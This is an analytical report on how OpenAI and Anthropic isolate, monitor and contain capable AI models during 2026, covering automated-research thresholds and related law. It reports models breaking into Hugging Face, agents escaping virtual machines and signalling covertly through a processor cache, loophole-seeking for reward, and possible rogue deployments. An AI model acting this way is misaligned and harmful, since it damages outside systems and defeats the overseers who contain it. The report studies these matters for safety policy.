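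OpenAI restated the policy on 18 November. Its proposal for common industry rules, at the end of that month, dealt with a different question.

### What replaces the internet, and what stays connected

To teach models to browse, OpenAI uses a large collection of web pages that it has stored and indexed, along with simulated versions of the web, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. The models have a web browser, a coding environment and tools for operating a computer, so they can search, open pages and practise using applications without visiting a real website. They can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing needs the internet.

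A model can learn to find facts on a page from a stored copy of the web, but the copy lacks features of the live web such as an online shop's changing stock and staff who answer messages. A simulation can reproduce some of these features if its developers thought to include them. UNN notes that nobody yet knows how well the approach works compared with training on the open internet.

The training computers still have some outside connections. Business Standard reports that OpenAI reduced the number after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing processes need a connection. When OpenAI had its own AI agents attack the environment, they found weaknesses in almost all the remaining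 services. The company says it has since made repairs and tightened its restrictions.

OpenAI's training environment is therefore not air-gapped. The models have no permitted route to the public internet, but the barrier has to let some traffic through. The classified clouds that run GPT-5.2 are more isolated, even though GPT-5.2 is far less able to attack its surroundings than Astra is.

OpenAI intends the arrangement to be temporary. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI will reconnect its models when its safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has given no criteria for deciding when that is. Anthropic will similarly keep its restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, which is about as vague.

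OpenAI went offline because of the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and these reasons are the best clue to its criteria for ending offline training. OpenAI can work on alignment and monitoring itself, but internet security depends on everyone who runs a website or maintains widely used software, and they may take years to catch up with models that are good at finding flaws. Offline training could end within months if better monitoring is enough, but could last a long time if OpenAI is waiting for all three to improve.

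### Three counterexamples of different strength

The offline policies of 2026 give three possible counterexamples to the claim:

| Case | Standing | Main reason for isolation | Extent of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra, from August | Treated as above Critical, then declared above | Astra's possible cyber ability | Strictest safeguards, with many jobs paused until they complied |
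| OpenAI's frontier training, from 1 October | Models not named, but probably at or near Critical | Risk of unauthorised actions online | No live internet, though some service connections remain |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations, from 9 October | No cyber threshold to compare with | Observed behaviour | At least some types of internet access removed |

Astra is the clearest case of a model isolated because of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it required the strictest safeguards because Astra "may have a critical level of cyber capability". GPT-5.2 was also above a capability threshold, but it was offline to protect secret documents.

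The October policy covers more models, but they are harder to compare with a threshold because OpenAI has neither said which models it is training nor rated each one. They very likely include successors to Astra, which was already on sale by October. A model partway through training may be weaker than Astra, and some runs may never produce a Critical model. But a developer can't easily predict when during a run a model will cross a threshold, so it makes sense to isolate the whole run.

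Anthropic's evaluations are the weakest of the three. Opus 5.5 is above the company's CB-1 threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic did not restrict internet access to stop anyone making a weapon. It did so because of how its models had behaved, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Because the restriction covers Haiku as well as Opus, it is evidence that Anthropic was worried about its models' conduct online, but outsiders can infer little from it about how dangerous any one model is.

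### Whether training counts as deployment

Someone defending the claim could reply that nobody has deployed these models. In the ordinary sense, a company deploys a model when people start using it for practical work, whereas training only produces a better version of the model. OpenAI's November post supports this usage, since it divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and counts training as research.

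The reply is right about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a stored dataset. The model does not act on anything during this stage, so it does not need an internet connection, however capable it is. If pretraining counted as isolated deployment, every large language model would be a trivial counterexample to the claim.

During reinforcement learning with tools, the model opens pages, runs code and operates applications over many steps, much as it would for a customer. The developer then uses the results to adjust the model, but the actions are still real. If the model has an internet connection, it can damage a stranger's computer during training as easily as after release.

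Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and withdrew researchers' access to it. Under a strict definition, the prototype was never deployed, but it still took part in an attack on another company.

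OpenAI now treats model development itself as hazardous. Its framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model. Campus Technology describes the August changes as a move away from treating thresholds mainly as a deployment question. The September guidelines would require documentation for a training run to continue, although OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. According to IT之家, the company has also built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

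It is therefore reasonable to count reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools as running a system, and to leave out pretraining.

The objection is still partly valid, because a model in training does no practical work for anyone. No developer is known to have declared a model Critical and then put it to everyday use offline because it was too dangerous to connect. OpenAI's training runs can show whether containment holds, but they provide much less evidence about whether a contained model can be useful, since OpenAI could stop them for 11 days without interrupting service to any customer.

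### Whether staff direction matters

A second reply is that these models are not really isolated, because people still direct them. Staff certainly have a lot of contact with them. UNN quotes an OpenAI security engineer who describes thousands of researchers constantly creating, changing and testing the environments where models train.

Direction by staff has no bearing on whether a model crosses a threshold. It is also a weak safeguard, because the model works out the steps of the task a researcher chooses. The incidents in July and September both happened during work that staff had set up and were directing.

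The changes the engineer describes pose a more serious problem for isolation, because each one could accidentally reopen a route to the internet. OpenAI has to keep its environments isolated while a large workforce rebuilds them every day, whereas DARPA could close off its contest machines in 2016 and leave them alone until the game ended.

Even so, the models in OpenAI's offline training come closer to being sealed than GPT-5.2 does. Only employees work with them, and they have no access to outside money or rented computers. The main reason not to call them sealed is that a few outside services remain.

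### Capability or behaviour

The hardest objection to answer is that the companies reacted mainly to what their models did, not to the thresholds.

This is largely true of Anthropic. The company said it introduced its October restrictions in response to incidents it found while reviewing its models' activity. According to UA.News, it attributed the behaviour partly to flawed training environments, which may have taught models that finding loopholes would earn a reward. Even a fairly weak model can learn to look for loopholes.

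OpenAI's case is different because the order of events separates the two motives. The company's August post presents the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra as separate developments, and Campus Technology confirms that Astra took no part in the break-in. So OpenAI singled out Astra for its strictest safeguards because of test results, not because of anything Astra had done to an outside company. The break-in probably made OpenAI stricter, but it doesn't explain why Astra needed stronger safeguards than Sol, which had been involved.

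OpenAI had mixed motives for the October policy. The policy applies to every frontier model in training, whatever its rating, and OpenAI strengthened it after the September incident. But behaviour and capability are hard to separate here, because a model needs both some skill and a tendency to try in order to get past a barrier built by professionals. OpenAI would have had much less reason to rebuild its research systems if its models had tried and failed.

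Outside pressure may also have played a part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the August changes came while frontier developers faced increased scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit came weeks after the offline policy and can't have caused it, but a company in OpenAI's position could have expected one.

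Anthropic has since decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that the company made this decision independently of any security incidents. The delay isn't another counterexample, because it doesn't involve isolating a model, but it makes it more plausible that developers respond to the capabilities they expect their models to have, and not only to past incidents.

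### Offline in development, online after release

On 1 October, OpenAI's customers were using Astra over the internet while the company trained its next models offline. A model can be offline during development and connected once it is finished, when it is, if anything, more capable. Most people would instead expect a dangerous system to stay offline and only a harmless one to be connected.

OpenAI isolates unfinished models because it knows less about them and can't yet rely on their alignment. If a model passes a safety review, employees start using it for practical work and can give it wider access. Another review follows before the model reaches customers. At each stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment and the controls built into the product, and less on isolation.

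The laboratory version of a model may also have fewer safeguards than the version on sale. In the July evaluation, OpenAI ran models with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products, to measure their maximum ability. Two versions of a model with similar skills can pose very different risks if only one will refuse to attack a hospital.

OpenAI also has some evidence that its reviews work. Astra behaved much better than Sol in the company's tests, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

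The objection is that a model keeps its abilities after release, when it can reach far more people and systems. Astra is Critical in a customer's browser as well as in the laboratory. The objection applies particularly to OpenAI's argument about the security of internet infrastructure. If so many websites are easy to break into that a model in training must be kept away from them, a released model can break into them just as easily.

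Evidence from tests on stored pages may also not carry over fully to the live internet. A model that behaves well on stored pages might behave differently on a live site, where its actions have real effects and it meets situations nobody simulated. OpenAI's period of internal use should catch some of these problems, because employees can connect the model to the real internet before customers get it. But employees probably don't use a model exactly as millions of customers do.

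UA.News reports that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for web search and computer use. A customer's agent needs both skills as soon as it goes online, and the October restrictions cover only Anthropic's internal work. The company is extending that training to both skills. ANI reports that, in tests, Anthropic's new tools for blocking unsafe behaviour stopped every incident the company had identified. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it ran the tests.

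The developers' reasoning is a good argument for being stricter with an unfinished model, but a weaker one for connecting a finished model to the internet. That decision depends on the quality of the evidence from training, and so far most of that evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its internal models and systems. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's findings may matter more for this objection, since a model that behaves well offline and badly online is the kind of model that incomplete evaluations would miss.

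## Whether automated AI research systems will be sealed first

No developer is known to have fully sealed a system above a dangerous-capability threshold, though OpenAI's offline training comes close. Systems that automate AI research could plausibly be the first, because a developer would have strong reasons to keep them private. They could also speed up the development of every other capability that the safety frameworks cover.

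### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds for this ability, but they set them at very different heights:

| Developer | Threshold | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |
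| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Automated R&D | The models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress has dramatically accelerated |

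To meet Anthropic's condition for replacing the researchers, models would have to substitute for every research scientist and research engineer at a cost within a factor of five. For a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

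Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since experiments still take time and computing power.

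OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold rate of progress. On Anthropic's example figures, a full year at that rate would multiply effective computing power by about 59,000 (9⁵). The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is much too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it is met. The three-year figure is correct if "several months" means about seven. The post also objects that OpenAI has never defined a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

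Its proposed replacement is a halt once models can complete half of the tasks that take people two months, as measured on METR's tests and judged by an independent body. This would be clearer, but nobody could apply it yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview handles tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of METR's current tests. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times longer.

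### A threshold met without a model

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in its IPO filing on 10 November that it had met its research threshold. Eight days earlier, it had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

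The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet the threshold. The model also does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without declaring that any model meets it. The two documents are compatible because the acceleration condition is about the pace of a whole company's work, to which many models and people contribute.

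The decision is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. A company selling shares also has a legal incentive to warn investors about risks early, which may have made Anthropic more willing to declare that the threshold had been met. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have declared any model above their own research thresholds.

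### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rated its work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

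Anthropic made these ratings itself, using its own models to assess Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to result from lenient grading, but the exact share is much less certain. The share also measures who does the work, and a company could automate a quarter of its tasks without progressing much faster if the remaining tasks limit its pace.

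METR measured the pace of progress more directly, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

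That interval includes 2, so the benchmark data alone can't show whether the rate has doubled. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some reasons for the wide range. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause.

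Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the estimates came from informal Slack polls and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be right if people now spend their time waiting for experiments or reviewing code.

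Estimates of the acceleration have risen during 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk was low, partly on the basis of a staff survey that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised for its sample size and framing. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

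In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. METR's later figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

OpenAI has published less that can be compared with this. It announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and will probably judge for itself whether it has met that target.

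In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a clear weakness in the agents' research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, the original authors may have favoured their own approach, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions.

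### Why a developer might seal a research system

Developers use their best research models themselves before they sell them. METR's assessment covers three recent Anthropic models that the company had not released, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, so staff could have used it for more than three months. A developer that never released such a model would already have cut it off from ordinary users.

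The weights would also be unusually valuable, because a thief could use them to make better models. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. If a description of the methods is too sensitive to publish, a model that can carry them out needs even more protection.

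Much of the work of automated AI research could continue without the live internet. Researchers can store papers, code libraries and datasets inside the network, and the experiments run on the developer's own clusters. Existing tests already supply research materials this way. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. OpenAI's offline training also suggests that ambitious work can continue without internet access, though the company has not shown that it goes equally well.

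Containment may be the strongest reason to seal automated AI research systems first. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This finding is tentative, and a minimal deployment might not last long or do much harm. But a research agent has more opportunity than most agents to start one, because launching jobs on large clusters is part of its work.

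### Why research systems are hard to seal

A research system needs an enormous amount of computing power, so the boundary to seal is very large. DARPA's 2016 contest machines fit on a stage. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. Only part of this capacity will go to research, but even a fraction of it would be far harder to guard and keep disconnected than a room of computers.

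Those costs also make it expensive to keep the best models in-house. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its operating margin in the latest quarter was still slightly negative. It needs to sell capable models, and customers will pay for the skills that make a model good at research, such as writing software and running experiments. A developer could keep a special research version in-house, but it would probably be selling very similar models within months.

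The system would also need the developer's own code, including the code that trains its successors. Anthropic warns in its policy that misaligned systems inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. A research system with no network connection could still plant a flaw in the next model, which the company itself would later release over the internet. Even a seal that fully prevented break-ins and theft would give little protection against this danger, which is the one most specific to AI research.

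Staff have to check the work, too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more. Cutting researchers off from the system would make that worse. If the system is offline but hundreds of people still read its output, approve its changes and carry its ideas to other projects, it isn't usefully isolated from the company.

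Anthropic's plans for the threshold rely mainly on monitoring. The company intends to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models, and pursue ambitious research on security. It already has about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checks every action before it happens. In August, the monitor blocked around 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, which comes to about 100,000 a week, of which humans see about 50.

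On those figures, people read roughly one transcript in every one to two million. That may be enough if the automated reviewers are good at picking out the worst cases, but Anthropic's figures do not show how many they miss. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, and include controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic has not committed to following these recommendations unilaterally, and they do not include disconnecting a research system either.

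OpenAI isolated Astra because of its possible cyber ability, which is also evidence against research systems being sealed first. Research ability may have contributed, since OpenAI's August post on pacing development gives "rapid progress in our internal research" as a further reason for urgency. It makes sense that cyber ability came first, because a network boundary directly limits hacking but only partly addresses the risks of a model that designs other models.

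### Secret internal deployment

Several writers have worried less about sealed research systems than about secret ones. The best-known argument is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that a developer can use a powerful model internally for a long time without the scrutiny that a public release brings. It describes two main dangers. A misaligned model could use its role in research to gain influence over its successors while humans lose track of the process, or a company could use automated research to gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Its recommendations include extending safety frameworks to internal use, setting rules for who may use a model and for what, and sharing more information with governments.

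*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the same month, tells a more detailed version of the story. A fictional American company keeps its best research agent from the public and uses it to build better ones. Chinese spies steal the agent's weights. A later model secretly works to pass its own goals, rather than the company's, to its successor. The scenario shows how theft and misalignment could occur in the same programme, but because it is fiction, it provides no evidence that either is likely.

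The company in Apollo's argument could keep its research model secret without isolating it, by running it on connected servers and telling nobody. Sealing the model would reduce some of the risk of escape or theft, but outsiders would have even fewer signs that it existed, such as customers' reports or unusual traffic. Apollo's concern would therefore apply more strongly to a sealed system than to a connected one, unless the developer let inspectors in.

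One reply is that Anthropic has let an outside evaluator in. It invited METR, gave it results from unreleased models, and let it publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. McCandlish adds that the company started this work before its September commitment to embedded outside evaluators, because progress was expected to keep accelerating. This is much more openness than Apollo could have cited in early 2025. But METR covered acceleration at only one company, by invitation, and the redactions force readers to take much of its reasoning on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public August report "understates" the acceleration, so anyone who relied only on that report would have been misled about the trend that worried Apollo.

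A more sceptical reply is that automated research is progressing too slowly, and needs too many people, for a secret takeoff. That was a reasonable forecast until this autumn. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi is much more alarmed, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

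The evidence now supports Apollo's view on speed. The evidence for its view on secrecy is weaker, because research that still involves most of a company's technical staff is hard to hide. News of Anthropic's acceleration reached METR and the press and appeared in a stock-market filing within months.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic may provide the first useful evidence. McCandlish promised a report on the company's progress against its threshold, along with new security measures. If those measures take research agents off the internet, and Anthropic gives their research ability as the reason, the case that such systems will be sealed first would be considerably stronger. More logging and better monitors would suggest that developers intend to keep research systems connected and watch them closely.

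OpenAI will face a similar choice when it decides that its safeguards justify reconnecting models in training. Reconnecting all of them would suggest that the offline policy was a response to hacking and unreliable behaviour. Reconnecting most models but leaving its research agents offline would be good evidence that OpenAI sees automated research as a separate reason for isolation.

The need for staff is easier to track, because Anthropic plans to publish its automation index regularly. As long as most work is at AL3 and AL4, people have to direct or supervise it, and sealing the system would hinder them. If a substantial share of the work reached AL5, much of that objection to sealing would disappear. The index would be more convincing if someone outside the company repeated the ratings, and if human experts began to accept agents' answers to open research questions like those Kirgis and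 colleagues used.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it also matters. Ordinary testing could explain a delay of three or four months. If a developer held a model back for a year, using it heavily for research and selling only weaker ones, that would mean it valued the model more for research than for sale. Such a developer could do without giving customers access to the model, but it would still have to decide whether to disconnect the model from the network.

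On present evidence, developers will probably take parts of their research systems offline before they seal a whole system. OpenAI's automated researcher will be a good test if it arrives near the March 2028 target. It would be the first sealed system of this kind if OpenAI ran it on a dedicated cluster, limited access to a few cleared staff and used no outside services. If OpenAI gave every employee access instead, it would be choosing speed over containment.

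## What makes developers connect or isolate a capable model

Developers have to choose between speed and containment for every capable model. They usually connect a finished model, because customers pay for work that happens online. They isolate models mostly during development, when no customer is waiting and nobody yet knows how the model will behave.

### Why the strongest models get connected

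People pay for an agent because it can look things up, run software, fill in forms and send messages for them. Campbell reports that OpenAI's recent models are meant for agents such as Dots, which browses the web and uses apps on a person's behalf. An agent with only a stored copy of the web could plan a holiday but couldn't book it.

Stronger models also seem to gain more from a connection. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of factual questions whose answers are hard to find online. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without a browser and 1.9% with one. OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, answered 9.9% without a browser. Deep Research, an agent that combined a strong reasoning model with web access, answered 51.5%.

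BrowseComp overstates how much internet access helps a model in general, because its questions were chosen to require a search and Deep Research had been trained for this kind of work. Access may add little when a model is proving a theorem or summarising a contract. No developer appears to have published how much of its revenue depends on live access, so the best evidence of the commercial incentive is the products that companies build.

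Training is another reason to connect a model to the internet. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI accepts that internet access is useful for teaching browsing and other web skills, but that it also gives a capable, misaligned agent the chance to affect systems outside the company's control.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* also argues that wide access is good for security. It says criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models, partly because so many organisations run old or badly maintained software. The plan therefore opposes limiting frontier cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations, though it also opposes unrestricted release. This is a good argument for giving defenders a model that finds and patches flaws, but a weaker one for sharing a model that writes exploits far better than anything criminals already have. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wide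 access.

### What isolation costs a developer

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for the cost, and there appears to be no independent estimate.

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and frontier training for 11 days in September. Together, the pauses give a rough estimate of 25 days lost, or almost 7% of a year. Isolation accounts for only part of this, because OpenAI also used the summer pause to expand its monitoring, but some jobs stayed paused for longer.

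Building a replacement for the internet is probably a large part of the cost of isolating a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that by 2025 OpenAI could train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. These are simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. They can share one stored copy of the web, so browsing gets cheaper per machine as training grows. Variety is harder to provide, because a researcher's new task may need a dataset, code library or service that nobody has copied. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom says that training draws on many different resources and tools.

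The boundary also needs constant testing. OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages to each other through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed what was in the cache, and another read the message by measuring how long data took to load. In the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company gives no figure for what this testing costs.

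Some of that spending is useful elsewhere. The attacking agents discovered zero-day flaws, and OpenAI contributed fixes to open-source software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the tools the company built for this work to help other defenders too.

A complete air gap would be much more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom reports that he also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI has avoided most of this burden by settling for what *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* (Pearl, 2026) calls "an incomplete form of air-gapping".

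Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that flaws in the outside services OpenAI kept connected gave the attacking agents "limited forms of internet access". The security team has to defend each connection that saves researchers time.

Isolation can also make tests less informative. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet*, a French article based on reporting by The Verge, explains that testing an agent in a closed environment can't show how it would treat live servers, real login systems or other agents at work. The article describes this as a trade-off rather than a fundamental technical problem. OpenAI seems to agree, since it says only that "most evaluation" can do without the live internet.

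The stored information also goes out of date. A coding agent that doesn't know about last month's security fix, for example, might recommend the flawed version of a library. Staff can refresh a developer's copy of the web, but each refresh brings new material across the boundary. An offline customer may have to wait longer for updates. Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly an agent's work deteriorates as its copy of the web ages.

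A developer may lose much of its ability to monitor an isolated model that runs on a customer's own network. If that network is air-gapped, the customer would have to run the monitors itself. OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at 20%, so a customer with ten processors would need about two more. It would also need staff who know how to respond to alerts.

A developer that isolates a model on its own computers can still monitor it. Containment is therefore cheaper and easier to supervise during development than after the model is sold, which helps explain why the clearest examples come from OpenAI's research environments.

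### What the law requires inside a company

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to isolate a model. They mostly deal with assessing risks, reporting incidents and giving governments access.

California's Senate Bill 53 is the most explicit about models that a company uses only internally. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. These duties apply even if the developer keeps the model offline.

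The risk process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internally used models that might circumvent oversight. This scope is fairly narrow, since the internal part would not cover a model that helps staff with dangerous biology but behaves obediently.

Senate Bill 53 could indirectly make isolation binding, because the state can seek a civil penalty if a large developer breaks its own published framework. If OpenAI added its offline training policy to that framework, reconnecting a model without first changing the framework could be a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer can avoid it by leaving isolation out of its framework.

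New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian law closely. The main practical difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The Act doesn't require developers to keep their models offline, though those that do might have fewer incidents to report.

European law mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. Under a recital to the AI Act, the Act's duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protecting the weights from theft by insiders. This protection extends to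 models that might copy themselves out, and the code recognises sandboxes as one way to prevent this. A sandbox can still have an internet connection, so the code does not require isolation.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts. Isolation could make inspection harder, because if a model runs only on a closed cluster, inspectors have to work on site or rely on the developer's tests. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

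The US federal measures of 2026 focus more on who gets access. An executive order in early June created a voluntary arrangement in which the government sees models that meet a classified threshold before anyone else outside the company. Because the preview is tied to a planned release, it might not cover a model that the developer never intends to release.

On 12 June, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, so the order effectively took two frontier models away from the public within days of Fable 5's launch. The order did not restrict what the models could connect to.

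A later White House directive comes closer to addressing containment. IANS reports that it told AI companies to secure their systems, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to the US government. Companies could do this by cutting off internet access, or by improving monitoring, reducing permissions or strengthening sandboxes.

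### What could bring more isolation

If a developer declares that a model has crossed another threshold, it might isolate that model. OpenAI's precautionary finding about Astra had this effect.

The next declaration may have less effect on isolation. Critical is already OpenAI's highest level in cybersecurity, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the next important declaration from either company would probably be about biology or automated research, where a network boundary removes less of the danger. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, and its plans for that threshold rely on logs and monitoring. Further declarations are likely if progress continues at its present speed, but they won't necessarily lead to more isolation. A declaration under Google DeepMind's cyber threshold would be a better reason to expect more isolation.

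Incidents have had a more consistent effect so far, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. The July break-in, which Fortune reports affected four services besides Hugging Face, led to tighter restrictions, as did the September escape and Anthropic's review of its own models' activity.

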